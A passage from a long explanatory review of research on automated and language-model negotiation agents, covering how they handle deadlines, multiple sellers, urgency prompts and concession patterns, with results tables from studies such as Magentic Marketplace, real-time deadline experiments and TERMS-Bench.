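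The randomly started buyer missed more than a third of its deals, and its negative utility means that on average it paid more than its own limit in the deals it made. Its average time was an excellent 0.8 seconds, so measuring only speed would not reveal either failure.

It is hard to tell why the better ANEGMA buyer sometimes settled early. The paper's text describes a penalty for delay, but its reward formula multiplies the buyer's gain by (t/T)^0.6, which grows over time. If the program used the formula as printed, it rewarded delay.

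The researchers also trained ANEGMA against imitative sellers and then moved it to a market with Conceder sellers. After 500 simulations there, it made a deal in 86.7% of negotiations, compared with 70.5% for a network that imitated CONAN and didn't continue learning. Someone buying one laptop won't collect that much experience, though a firm that buys from hundreds of suppliers might.

None of the sellers learned the buyer's schedule and waited for its last offer, so these tests don't measure how exploitable the buyer is. Some of the simulated buyers may also have had little choice of seller. In the comparison between strategies, about a third of the markets had eight to twelve traders and ten buyers for every seller, so roughly one seller each.

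### Competitions with more than one deal

Since 2019, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which held the 2011 tournament, has included a Supply Chain Management League in which programs run simulated factories. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for 2026 explains that a factory manager can conduct several negotiations at once, and that the value of one deal generally depends on the others. For example, a factory that buys materials also needs customers for what it makes. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) adds that there is no central market to fall back on. An agent's alternatives are therefore other negotiations, which may also fail.

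The competition's other main league turned to successive deals in 2025. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), a central agent met several opponents one after another, with deadlines that could range from 10 to 1,000 rounds. In one sample scenario, a job hunter keeps the best of several offers. Like the laptop buyer, the job hunter can take risks in the early negotiations because more will follow.

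In another scenario, a buyer wants ten units from four sellers, each of whom can sell at most five. An early failure makes the later sellers more important, because the buyer still needs several of them. According to the rules, a seller is in a stronger position in the buyer's last negotiation than in the first. In the dinner scenario, the central agent never cancels an agreement, so a bad early deal can rule out a better combination later.

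ANAC lists two joint winners for 2025, RUFL from Rutgers University and SAC Agent from the University of Tehran. The score gave equal weight to an agent's results as the central party and as one of that party's opponents. A good overall score therefore doesn't show whether an agent protected itself from late demands or was good at making them.

In 2026 the Automated Negotiation League went back to two-party bargaining, while the supply-chain league continued to test simultaneous negotiations. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* describes the two-party task as misleading the opponent while still getting a good deal, with rewards for both.

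### Language-model agents in markets with many sellers

An LLM agent benefits from other sellers only if it waits to hear from them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents acting for buyers could search for simulated restaurants and contractors, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. The agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, in its least biased result, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

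A buyer loses nothing when its agent chooses the first of several equally good proposals, but the agent may pay before a better one arrives. An agent buying a laptop that accepts an opening demand of $780 gains $20 and gives up a fallback worth $112.50. A seller facing such an agent would do better to answer quickly with a high price than to wait for a deadline.

A related experiment found that more choice could leave consumers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total value that consumers gained after paying fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept their early proposals.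 They didn't report varying the deadline, so these results don't show whether an agent with more time would wait for a second proposal.

Those models are fairly old, but some from 2026 also did worse in larger markets. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The average score was 5.7 points out of 100 lower in markets with several parties on each side than in two-party negotiations. The score rewards agreements with a high joint value, so it doesn't show whether buyers or sellers lost more.

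Competition helped some sellers in Project Deal, the office marketplace that Anthropic ran with its employees' belongings. A Claude Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. When Claude Haiku sold the same ruby, it asked $40 and accepted $35. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. The researchers did not report varying deadlines. The system chose at random which agent acted next, so a seller couldn't gain by replying faster.

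The gap between Opus and Haiku may not carry over to markets with models from several companies. Liang and Xu found that in two-party negotiations, the more capable model usually did better within a family, but not across providers. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus when selling to other providers' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. A buyer choosing among several sellers could benefit from learning which agents concede most, as well as comparing their opening prices.

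Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, come closer to testing a deadline, though from the seller's side. An LLM seller could send seven messages in total to three buyers, and at most three to any one. It couldn't bargain fully with everyone, so it had to find the buyer with the highest budget before its messages ran out. The researchers made the buyers' opening offers similar, so the offers revealed little about who could pay most.

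GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted an average of 2.94 buyers but sold to the one with the highest budget in 38.2% of its deals, barely better than choosing at random. It made a deal in 68.0% of negotiations and captured 18.1% of the difference between its cost and the list price in those deals. A much smaller Qwen model that the researchers had trained for the task made a deal in 82.8% of negotiations, captured 70.0% of that difference, and sold to the highest-budget buyer 99.5% of the time.

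The trained seller succeeded largely by holding out. In one negotiation over a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99, it kept asking for the full price in each thread. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model had bargained with only one buyer and sold the product for $19, 25 cents above cost. The buyers in these tests were LLM agents already trained to bargain, but they still made large concessions to a firm seller.

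Liu and colleagues then gave the seller five buyers and nine messages. GPT-5.1 made a deal in 95.1% of negotiations and captured 42.1% of the available margin in those deals. The trained seller made a deal in 70.7% of negotiations but captured 77.0% of the margin when it did, so its firmness earned it more on average. A seller who had to clear its stock that day might still have preferred GPT-5.1 for its higher deal rate.

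These changes can't be attributed to the extra messages alone, because the researchers also changed the number of buyers, their budgets, their opening offers and the models that represented them. To measure the effect of the deadline, they would need to compare otherwise identical markets with seven and nine messages.

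## Whether language-model agents keep track of a deadline

The LLM seller that Liu and colleagues tested had a limit of seven messages, and it could work out how many were left from the conversation. It could not have tracked a seven-minute deadline this way. A program on a fixed concession curve reads the computer's clock before every offer, but an LLM agent writes its reply from the text it is given, which doesn't show how long anything took unless the software around the model adds the time.

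Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model learns from its training data how long tasks take people, and can read a timestamp if given one, but has no access to its own speed or to the time it has already spent writing. The same 200 tokens of code (tokens are the word fragments that models write in) might take four seconds on a data-centre chip and twenty on a home computer. When Garikaparthi asked models how long a task would take them, GPT-5's estimate was typically six times too high. When asked afterwards how long tasks had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for 8-second tasks, and 30 seconds for ten-minute ones.

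### Four to six minutes to agree on a job contract

Poor time estimates may not matter in a negotiation if the agent hurries anyway. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* by having two copies of the same model negotiate a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The two agents had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date, vacation and location. Each had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points.

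The two sides' interests were directly opposed on some issues, but others allowed trades. The manager got 4,000 points for the earliest start date and only 1,200 for giving no vacation, while the candidate got 4,000 for ten days of vacation and only 1,200 for the latest start date. If each gave way on the issue worth less to them, both got 4,000. The points tables imply that the best possible contract was worth a combined 23,800 points.

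The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate a spoken conversation, the researchers deducted the time each message would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and they told both agents about this rule. A typical 93-word message used 37 seconds. In the control condition, the agents were told only the total limit, at the start. In the other condition, each incoming message also included a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each limit in each condition.

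They began with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

| Time limit | Deals, total limit only | Deals, with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown made agents much more willing to accept offers but barely changed the offers they made. The last offer in a negotiation was worth an average of 19,476 points to the two sides together without the countdown and 19,454 with it, more than twice the 9,000 points that their outside options were worth combined. The agents used roughly 630 words per negotiation in both conditions. For the same time limit and the same value to the recipient, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by more than six. Without it, most pairs were still bargaining over a good contract when the negotiation ended.

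The charge for speaking time didn't cause this result, because the countdown still raised the deal rate when Sehgal and colleagues removed the charge and shortened the limits to match. The rate rose from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit, and from 83% to 96% with 60 seconds. At 15 seconds almost no negotiations ended in a deal, with or without the countdown, and from 120 seconds upwards all of them did. So the agents finish if they have enough time, and the countdown mattered most when the limit was a little shorter than the time they would otherwise have taken.

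A harder scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator and the parties must settle eight issues, supports the main result only weakly. The countdown raised the deal rate from zero to between 3% and 5% at the three longest limits.

### The same deadline in turns

Sehgal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1-chat-latest with a limit on messages instead of seconds. When the two agents could send a total of five to nine messages, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. Only five of the 500 negotiations failed, all when an agent chose its outside option. Under the time limits, the same model had nearly always failed even though it averaged 6.7 messages, which was enough to reach a deal.

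In the revised paper, the researchers call the comparison between time limits and turn limits a diagnostic contrast, and they leave open how much of the gap comes from the model misjudging the time. The two tests differ in more than the unit of measurement. Under a turn limit, a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one, and different plans become sensible.

Other evidence suggests that models may judge time by the number of turns. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which some earlier information might have gone out of date. The models could look it up again or answer from what they had. With timestamps on every message, no model's choices matched people's more than 65% of the time, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The models looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without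 timestamps, and the researchers suspect they used the number of turns to judge how stale the information was.

A bargaining agent that judged time by the number of exchanges would be at a disadvantage against a seller who answers slowly, because after two exchanges it would treat the negotiation as having just begun, even if the deadline was near.

Many tests of agents avoid the problem by fixing how much time each turn takes. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), Barres, Mekala and colleagues put agents through simulated workdays in which every turn takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is used. This makes the comparison between fast and slow models fair, so a missed deadline reflects poor judgement instead of slow hardware. But an agent can pass such a test by counting turns. In their bargaining experiments, Liang and Xu discounted the value of a deal once per round, so their agents didn't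 need a clock either.

### Urgency phrases, reminders and self-timing

If the agents can hurry when a deadline is set in turns, something must prevent them from doing so when it is set in seconds. Sehgal and colleagues tried three other ways of giving the agents information about time.

In one condition, every incoming message carried the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency" instead of a countdown. The phrase was the same from the first reply to the last, so it gave no information about how much time was left. Yet GPT-5.1-chat-latest made more deals with it than with the countdown, and the difference was significant at 360 seconds and over all three limits together. This rules out the explanations that the model negotiates too slowly or ignores deadlines altogether. The countdown gave the model an exact figure, such as "137 seconds left", but the model accepted deals less often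 with that figure than when it was told to hurry.

The agents in the control condition may have lost track of the limit because they had read it only once, several messages earlier. To check, the researchers repeated the total limit on every turn without saying how much of it remained. In a further test, they told the agents to work out the remaining time before each reply by estimating the number of words exchanged so far and dividing by 2.5 words per second. The researchers collected new baselines for each test. Each deal rate in the table combines all three limits and is based on 300 negotiations.

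| Model | Addition | Total limit only | With the addition | With countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated total | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated total | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated total | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

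Repeating the time limit helped two models a little and the third not at all, so forgetting the limit is at most a small part of the explanation. When told to keep time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the true countdown, GPT-4.1 got less than half of the countdown's benefit, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help.

The formula may partly explain GPT-5-mini's result. It counts only speaking time, but the clock also ran while the models were reasoning, and GPT-5-mini reasons at length before each message. In the main experiment, its messages took up about 151 seconds of speaking time per negotiation, half of the average limit. An agent following the formula would have estimated that half its time was left when the clock ran out. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the formula would have missed only about a sixth of the time. The formula can't fully explain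 the result, though. When the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the limit, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations without any help, but in only 21%, 52% and 60% at the three limits when it had to estimate the time.

Models can relate the length of a text to the time it takes to write. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of replies of different lengths, and they picked the one that had taken longer in 67% to 92% of cases. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, the models' answers were shorter by an average of 10.6% on an easy set of questions and 5.5% on the hardest. In a game where the model had to reach a bomb before it went off and every word of reasoning used up time, two of the four models tested wrote steadily less as the displayed countdown fell. These results fit those of Sehgal and colleagues,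 because whenever a model sped up, the text had either called for speed or shown the time.

A model can also state the time correctly and then fail to use it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the record of an earlier conversation. In one example, the conversation was about a medical check-up on 6 May, and the user returned on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. The assistants reliably looked up the date, and many noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but then told the user to prepare for it. Supplying the current date didn't always prevent this error, but adding a line stating that the date had passed eliminated it. The five models tested were fairly recent, mostly from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, though none was among the strongest available. Tracking dates a month apart is also much easier than tracking the last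 forty seconds of a negotiation.

Whether a model handles a deadline correctly can depend on how the information is worded. According to *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025), some models that judged perfectly whether a deadline allowed an action lost 25 to 62 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers rephrased the same question. The models that failed recommended going ahead every time. A countdown that helps one model keep track of a deadline may therefore do little for another model, or for the same model if it is phrased differently.

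### Long messages and slow reasoning

Sehgal and colleagues ran the main experiment on ten configurations of seven models. The table shows deal rates over all three limits. The message counts, message lengths and reasoning come from the runs without a countdown.

| Configuration | Messages per negotiation | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message | Deals, total limit only | Deals, with countdown |
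|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 106 | 0 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 48 | 0 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 93 | 65 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 216 | 61 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 208 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 153 | 615 | 0% | 3.7% |
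| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 3.2 | 142 | 785 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 | 0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten differences are statistically significant, and two of those five are rises from zero to 3% or 4%. The countdown made a large difference to three models, all from OpenAI. It made no difference to Qwen3-8B when run without reasoning, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

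Every configuration that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages per negotiation almost always failed to reach a deal, with or without the countdown. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this to slow reasoning for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, and they don't treat those runs as clean tests of time awareness. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed because it bargained badly. But without reasoning, its messages also averaged 208 words and took 83 seconds each, so a pair of agents had time for only about three messages to settle seven issues. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. The researchers never tested a limit of three turns, so it isn't clear whether any model could have reached a deal in so few.

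The agents knew that longer messages took more time, so they could have written shorter ones. Even with the countdown, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning only cut its messages from 208 words to 200.

Slow reasoning has caused similar failures outside negotiation. *Gaia2* (2026) tests assistants in an environment that keeps changing while they work. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score of any model, but it completed none of the tasks that depended on timing. At minimal effort it completed 5.2% of them. When the researchers stopped counting the time the model spent generating text, its high-effort score on those tasks rose to 34.4%.

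*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a live bargaining game for people with AI help. Gemini 2.5 Pro played slightly better in simulations than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the game used Flash because it responded in about 11 seconds, while Pro took more than 40. If the laptop buyer had ten minutes, an agent that needed 40 seconds per reply could make at most fifteen offers, even if the seller answered instantly.

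### Who gains when the agent ignores the clock

When the agents in these experiments fail, they miss a deal, and neither side profits. A seller who refuses every offer until the last minute is relying on the buyer to notice the deadline. If the buyer's agent doesn't notice, the seller gets no late concession and probably no sale.

Sehgal and colleagues don't show that a countdown makes an agent overpay either. Both sides in each negotiation were copies of one model with the same information about time, and neither was trying to outwait the other. The researchers report only the combined value of the offers, so readers can't tell whether the manager or the candidate gave up more. To test for overpayment, an experiment would have to give the countdown to only one side or include an opponent who knows about it and holds out. The extra deals came from agents accepting offers they would otherwise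 have countered, which was good for both sides here but is also what a patient opponent would want.

In the experiment, the software placed the urgency phrase in front of the other side's message, for both agents. An opponent could type much the same words into its own message. The experiment didn't test this, and a model may well give less weight to a counterpart's claim about a deadline than to a notice from its own software. If it doesn't, an opponent could hurry it with very little effort.

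There is also no human baseline, so it's unclear how much better people would have done negotiating the same contract with a 300-second limit and no way to check the time. People often settle in the final moments before a deadline, but they can usually see a clock. The figures for GPT-5.1-chat-latest are also not very stable, because OpenAI could change the model behind that name. Its deal rate with a countdown was 32% in the first runs and about 23% in the later ones.

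### Newer models with a clock

These negotiations used models from 2025. For models released since mid-2026, the closest evidence comes from tests in which an agent works alone. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to spend a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, on each of 222 tasks. All three agents could check the time at any point.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Runs that went over by more than 5% | Typical error factor |
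|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 1.77 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 2.86 |

At least one current model, GPT-6 Astra, can keep to a time limit fairly well. When researchers asked each model to work sixteen times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked about twelve times as long and Fable 5.1 about twice as long. Swapping the software that surrounds the two models changed little, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

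The instruction asked the agents to use all of the time, not to finish within it, so running slightly over did no harm. In a negotiation, however, an acceptance that arrives 5% late has no effect. Most of Astra's overruns came on the shortest requests, which are the closest in length to the job negotiations.

The newer models still depend on outside clues to judge how long they have worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a finished task had taken it. With the full session record, including timestamps and the duration of each step, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was 7%. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of more than five, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short question-and-answer tasks, which offer few other clues to how long they took.

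*Words to World* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated environment that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. On 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 met every requirement on ten, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on eight. The agents had to schedule actions and check that the actions took effect in time, which is more like meeting a deadline than filling an hour is.

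A clock also helps only if the agent checks it early enough. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard question, Fable 5.1 reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the time and answered after fifteen. In a ten-minute negotiation, it would have reached the deadline without making an offer.

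## How language-model agents concede and what urgency costs them

An agent with a time-dependent tactic follows a formula chosen by its programmer, so anyone who knows the formula, opening price, limit and deadline can calculate its last offer. Researchers have to infer an LLM agent's concession pattern from its offers, much as an opponent would, because the agent normally has no such formula.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied four small OpenAI models that bargained with copies of themselves over a house. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar houses had sold for. The seller's private limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, which left $10,000 to divide. Each model negotiated 100 times, and the researchers compared the models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment.

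To each side's offers they fitted an S-shaped curve:

offer at turn x = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, climbs from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The offers therefore run between d − b and d + b, while a sets how abruptly they move and c sets when. The time-dependent formula can only speed up or slow down. The S-curve can also describe someone who holds firm, gives way in the middle and then holds firm again. (When the paper quotes the older formula, it swaps the Conceder and Boulware labels.)

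Suppose the laptop buyer follows such a curve with d = 650, b = 150, a = 0.5 and c = 2.5. It offers $505 in round one, $581 in round four, $719 in round six and $764 in round seven. A seller at round seven can gain only $34 more by waiting until round ten, compared with $153 against the Boulware buyer with the same limit.

Shah and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers. Burstiness is the peak speed of concession, calculated by rescaling a and b to run from zero to one across all the negotiations and multiplying them. The rigidity index is

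1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which the offers move fastest. For the laptop buyer, that stretch lasts 2.64 of the ten rounds, so the index is 0.74. With a = 0.2 it would last 6.6 rounds and the index would be 0.34. The name is a little misleading, since an agent with a high index may concede a great deal. It just does so in a short burst.

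These are the results when the two sides could write messages as well as name prices:

| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's burstiness | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
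| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

People split the surplus evenly, while models acting as sellers gave most or all of it away. Removing the messages changed the median prices by no more than $500. Models acting as buyers conceded more steadily than human buyers, but the model sellers' concession curves were quite similar to those of human sellers. GPT-4o-mini sellers matched human sellers almost exactly on both measures and still sold for $5,000 less. The price evidently depends on where a concession curve starts and stops as well as on its shape.

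Prices were low partly because three of the four models' sellers often disclosed their limits early. The instructions may also have contributed. In the buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a related test, the buyer's target is $225,000, which is also the seller's limit. A buyer that kept returning to $225,000 may just have been following instructions, although the researchers interpret this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain.

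The fitted curves are also less informative than they look, because negotiations lasted five or six turns, which left each curve with nearly as many adjustable parameters as offers to fit. The printed prompts set no deadline, so the curves describe how offers moved until the two sides agreed and can't show whether a model saves its concessions for the end of the available time.

### Urgency in the instructions

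In a further test, Shah and colleagues gave one side or both a reason to hurry. The pressed buyer had young children, a wife who wanted a house as soon as possible, and no other seller to turn to. The pressed seller wanted to get rid of the house in a recession, "come what may". Relaxed buyers and sellers had alternatives and no reason to rush. When only one side's circumstances changed, these were the median prices, in thousands of dollars:

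| Model | Relaxed buyer | Pressed buyer | Relaxed seller | Pressed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 230.0 | 233.8 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 235.0 | 233.8 | 226.3 | 235.0 |

If urgency is costly, the pressed buyer should pay more than the relaxed one, and the pressed seller should get less. Of the eight comparisons, only the one for GPT-4.1-mini's buyer fits that pattern. Five show no difference, and both of o4-mini's go the opposite way, with its pressed seller getting $8,700 more than its relaxed one. When the researchers left out the description of the house and its neighbours, again only one of the eight comparisons went the expected way. In that one, GPT-4.1-nano's pressed buyer paid $235,000 and its relaxed buyer paid $231,000, a difference equal to 40% of the surplus.

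The results are weak evidence that these agents resist pressure. Even when relaxed, GPT-4o-mini sold at the lowest price it could accept, and GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini bought at the highest price they could pay, so urgency could not have worsened their prices. Where it could have, the models mostly seem to have ignored their circumstances. The side under pressure also had worse alternatives than the relaxed side, so even a clear difference in price would not have isolated the effect of urgency.

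### Thirteen models against a programmed counterpart

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better. Their test of four small models from one company can't support such a broad claim. Self-play also makes the claim harder to test, because a better model playing the seller faces a better buyer too.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by having every model bargain with the same program. In its test, TERMS-Bench, the model and the program negotiate a single price, usually between 0 and 100, over up to ten rounds. The program has a private limit, an urgency level between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Formulas determine the prices it offers and whether it accepts. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

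In each round, the program moves some fraction of the way from its last offer to its limit. Apart from random noise, that fraction is

0.12 + 0.28 × urgency − reaction to the agent's recent concessions

plus 0.10 if it is conciliatory or minus 0.10 if it is aggressive. Suppose it were the laptop seller, asking $900 with a $600 limit, neutral in stance and facing a buyer that had not moved. With an urgency of 0.1, its next three prices would be $856, $818 and $786. With an urgency of 0.9, they would be $788, $718 and $674. Urgency also makes it more likely to accept. In the first of ten rounds, it accepts an offer exactly at its limit 22% of the time with an urgency of 0.1 and 39% of the time with 0.9.

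The reaction term penalises agents that concede quickly. The toughest version of the program, when aggressive and moderately urgent, stops conceding to an agent that has been giving up 10% of the price range per round. But it doesn't work out the agent's schedule or hold out for the last offer. The test therefore measures how well agents bargain with a reactive opponent, not how exploitable they are near a deadline.

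Each of the 13 models played 1,800 negotiations. The table covers the 1,200 in which a deal was possible. In the other 600, the buyer's limit was below the seller's. The last two rows show simple programs that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit with every offer.

| Agent | Deals made | Surplus share | Share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
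| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
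| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 36.3% |
| Fixed 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Fixed 1% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 29.6% |

GPT-4o-mini, the only model both groups tested, finished far behind the rest, so better models clearly can bargain better. But the improvement isn't steady. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6, and Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weights model, beat GPT-5.5. The advantage of a better model can also be small. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%.

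Doubao made almost every possible deal, but its share of the surplus was 17 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals and got only about a third of the surplus in those it made. When no profitable deal was possible, the models almost never agreed to a deal. Qwen made one such deal in 600 negotiations, and the others made none.

Twelve of the 13 models got a larger share in completed deals as sellers than as buyers, typically by about four points. In the house negotiations, by contrast, sellers gave away nearly everything, so these results don't support a general claim that LLM agents do better in one role.

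### Firm and yielding styles

Among the programs with fixed concessions, the one that conceded 1% at a time did worse than the one that conceded 30%, so holding firm is not enough to do well. The counterpart almost never accepted the 1% program's offers, and nearly all of that program's deals came from accepting the counterpart's price. By contrast, the counterpart accepted the model's offer in about 80% of Opus 4.7's deals.

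Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles. The two Claude models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro open high (when selling) and then concede in small steps. Grok and Doubao also open firmly but concede sooner. GPT-5.4 tends to move towards the other side's figure and accept it, while GPT-4o-mini tends to refuse and leave. The remaining five fall in the middle.

In one negotiation, Opus 4.6 was selling to a buyer who could pay up to 82.6, and its own limit was 49.6. It asked for 88, then 83 and eventually 79, which the buyer accepted, giving Opus 89% of the surplus. In another, GPT-4o-mini was selling to a buyer who could pay up to 51.6, and its own limit was 30.9. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation.

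Zhang and colleagues' example for GPT-5.4 seems to show the opposite of what they take from it. The model was selling with a limit of 17.8 to a buyer with a limit of 29.7. It came down from 55 to 34.9 over seven rounds, then accepted 29.72. The researchers put its share of the surplus at about zero because the price ended at the buyer's limit, but a seller that gets the buyer's limit has taken the whole surplus. Many small concessions can work very well against a program that moves closer to its own limit in every round.

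The models that held firm took longer to reach a deal. When they were selling and made the first offer, Doubao averaged 2.1 rounds and got 55% of the surplus, while Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds and got at least 75%. Delay did not reduce the agents' payoffs. On those averages, Doubao's faster deals would have been worth as much as Opus 4.6's only if each extra round had reduced the gain by about 13%.

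Zhang and colleagues did charge for time in a smaller test. Each model ran a trading firm through 50 negotiations in a row, starting with $100 and paying $8 per negotiation plus $1 per round. GLM-5.1, which bargained longest in the main test, finished with $443 on average, and four other models finished with $380 to $416. Grok finished with $110 and GPT-4o-mini with $21. Four runs per model are too few to rank the top five reliably, but slow bargaining clearly didn't ruin them.

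Most deals came well before round ten, so these results provide little evidence about how the models behave close to a deadline. Each model kept its style when the counterpart's behaviour changed, and styles differed considerably more between models than within one model. An opponent who knows which model it faces may therefore be able to predict, before seeing an offer, roughly how that model will concede, though nobody in this test tried to exploit this.

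Instructions can shift the pattern to some extent. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite the strategy section of GPT-5's prompt over many trial negotiations. The new prompt advised, among other things, opening firmly, conceding in small and shrinking steps, and accepting early if the offer was already very good. On new negotiations, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The score is the agent's share of the surplus when a deal is possible, and 1 for walking away when it isn't. However, the rewritten prompt made about a tenth of the possible deals fail. The agent overpaid less and missed more deals, which was worthwhile on average but might not be for someone who needs a particular laptop.

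### Pressure in the wording

In job-contract experiments, Sehgal and colleagues showed that an urgency phrase from an agent's own software makes the agent accept more offers. They did not establish whether an opponent's wording could have the same effect. TERMS-Bench provides some evidence on this question, because the counterpart's words never alter the prices it offers.

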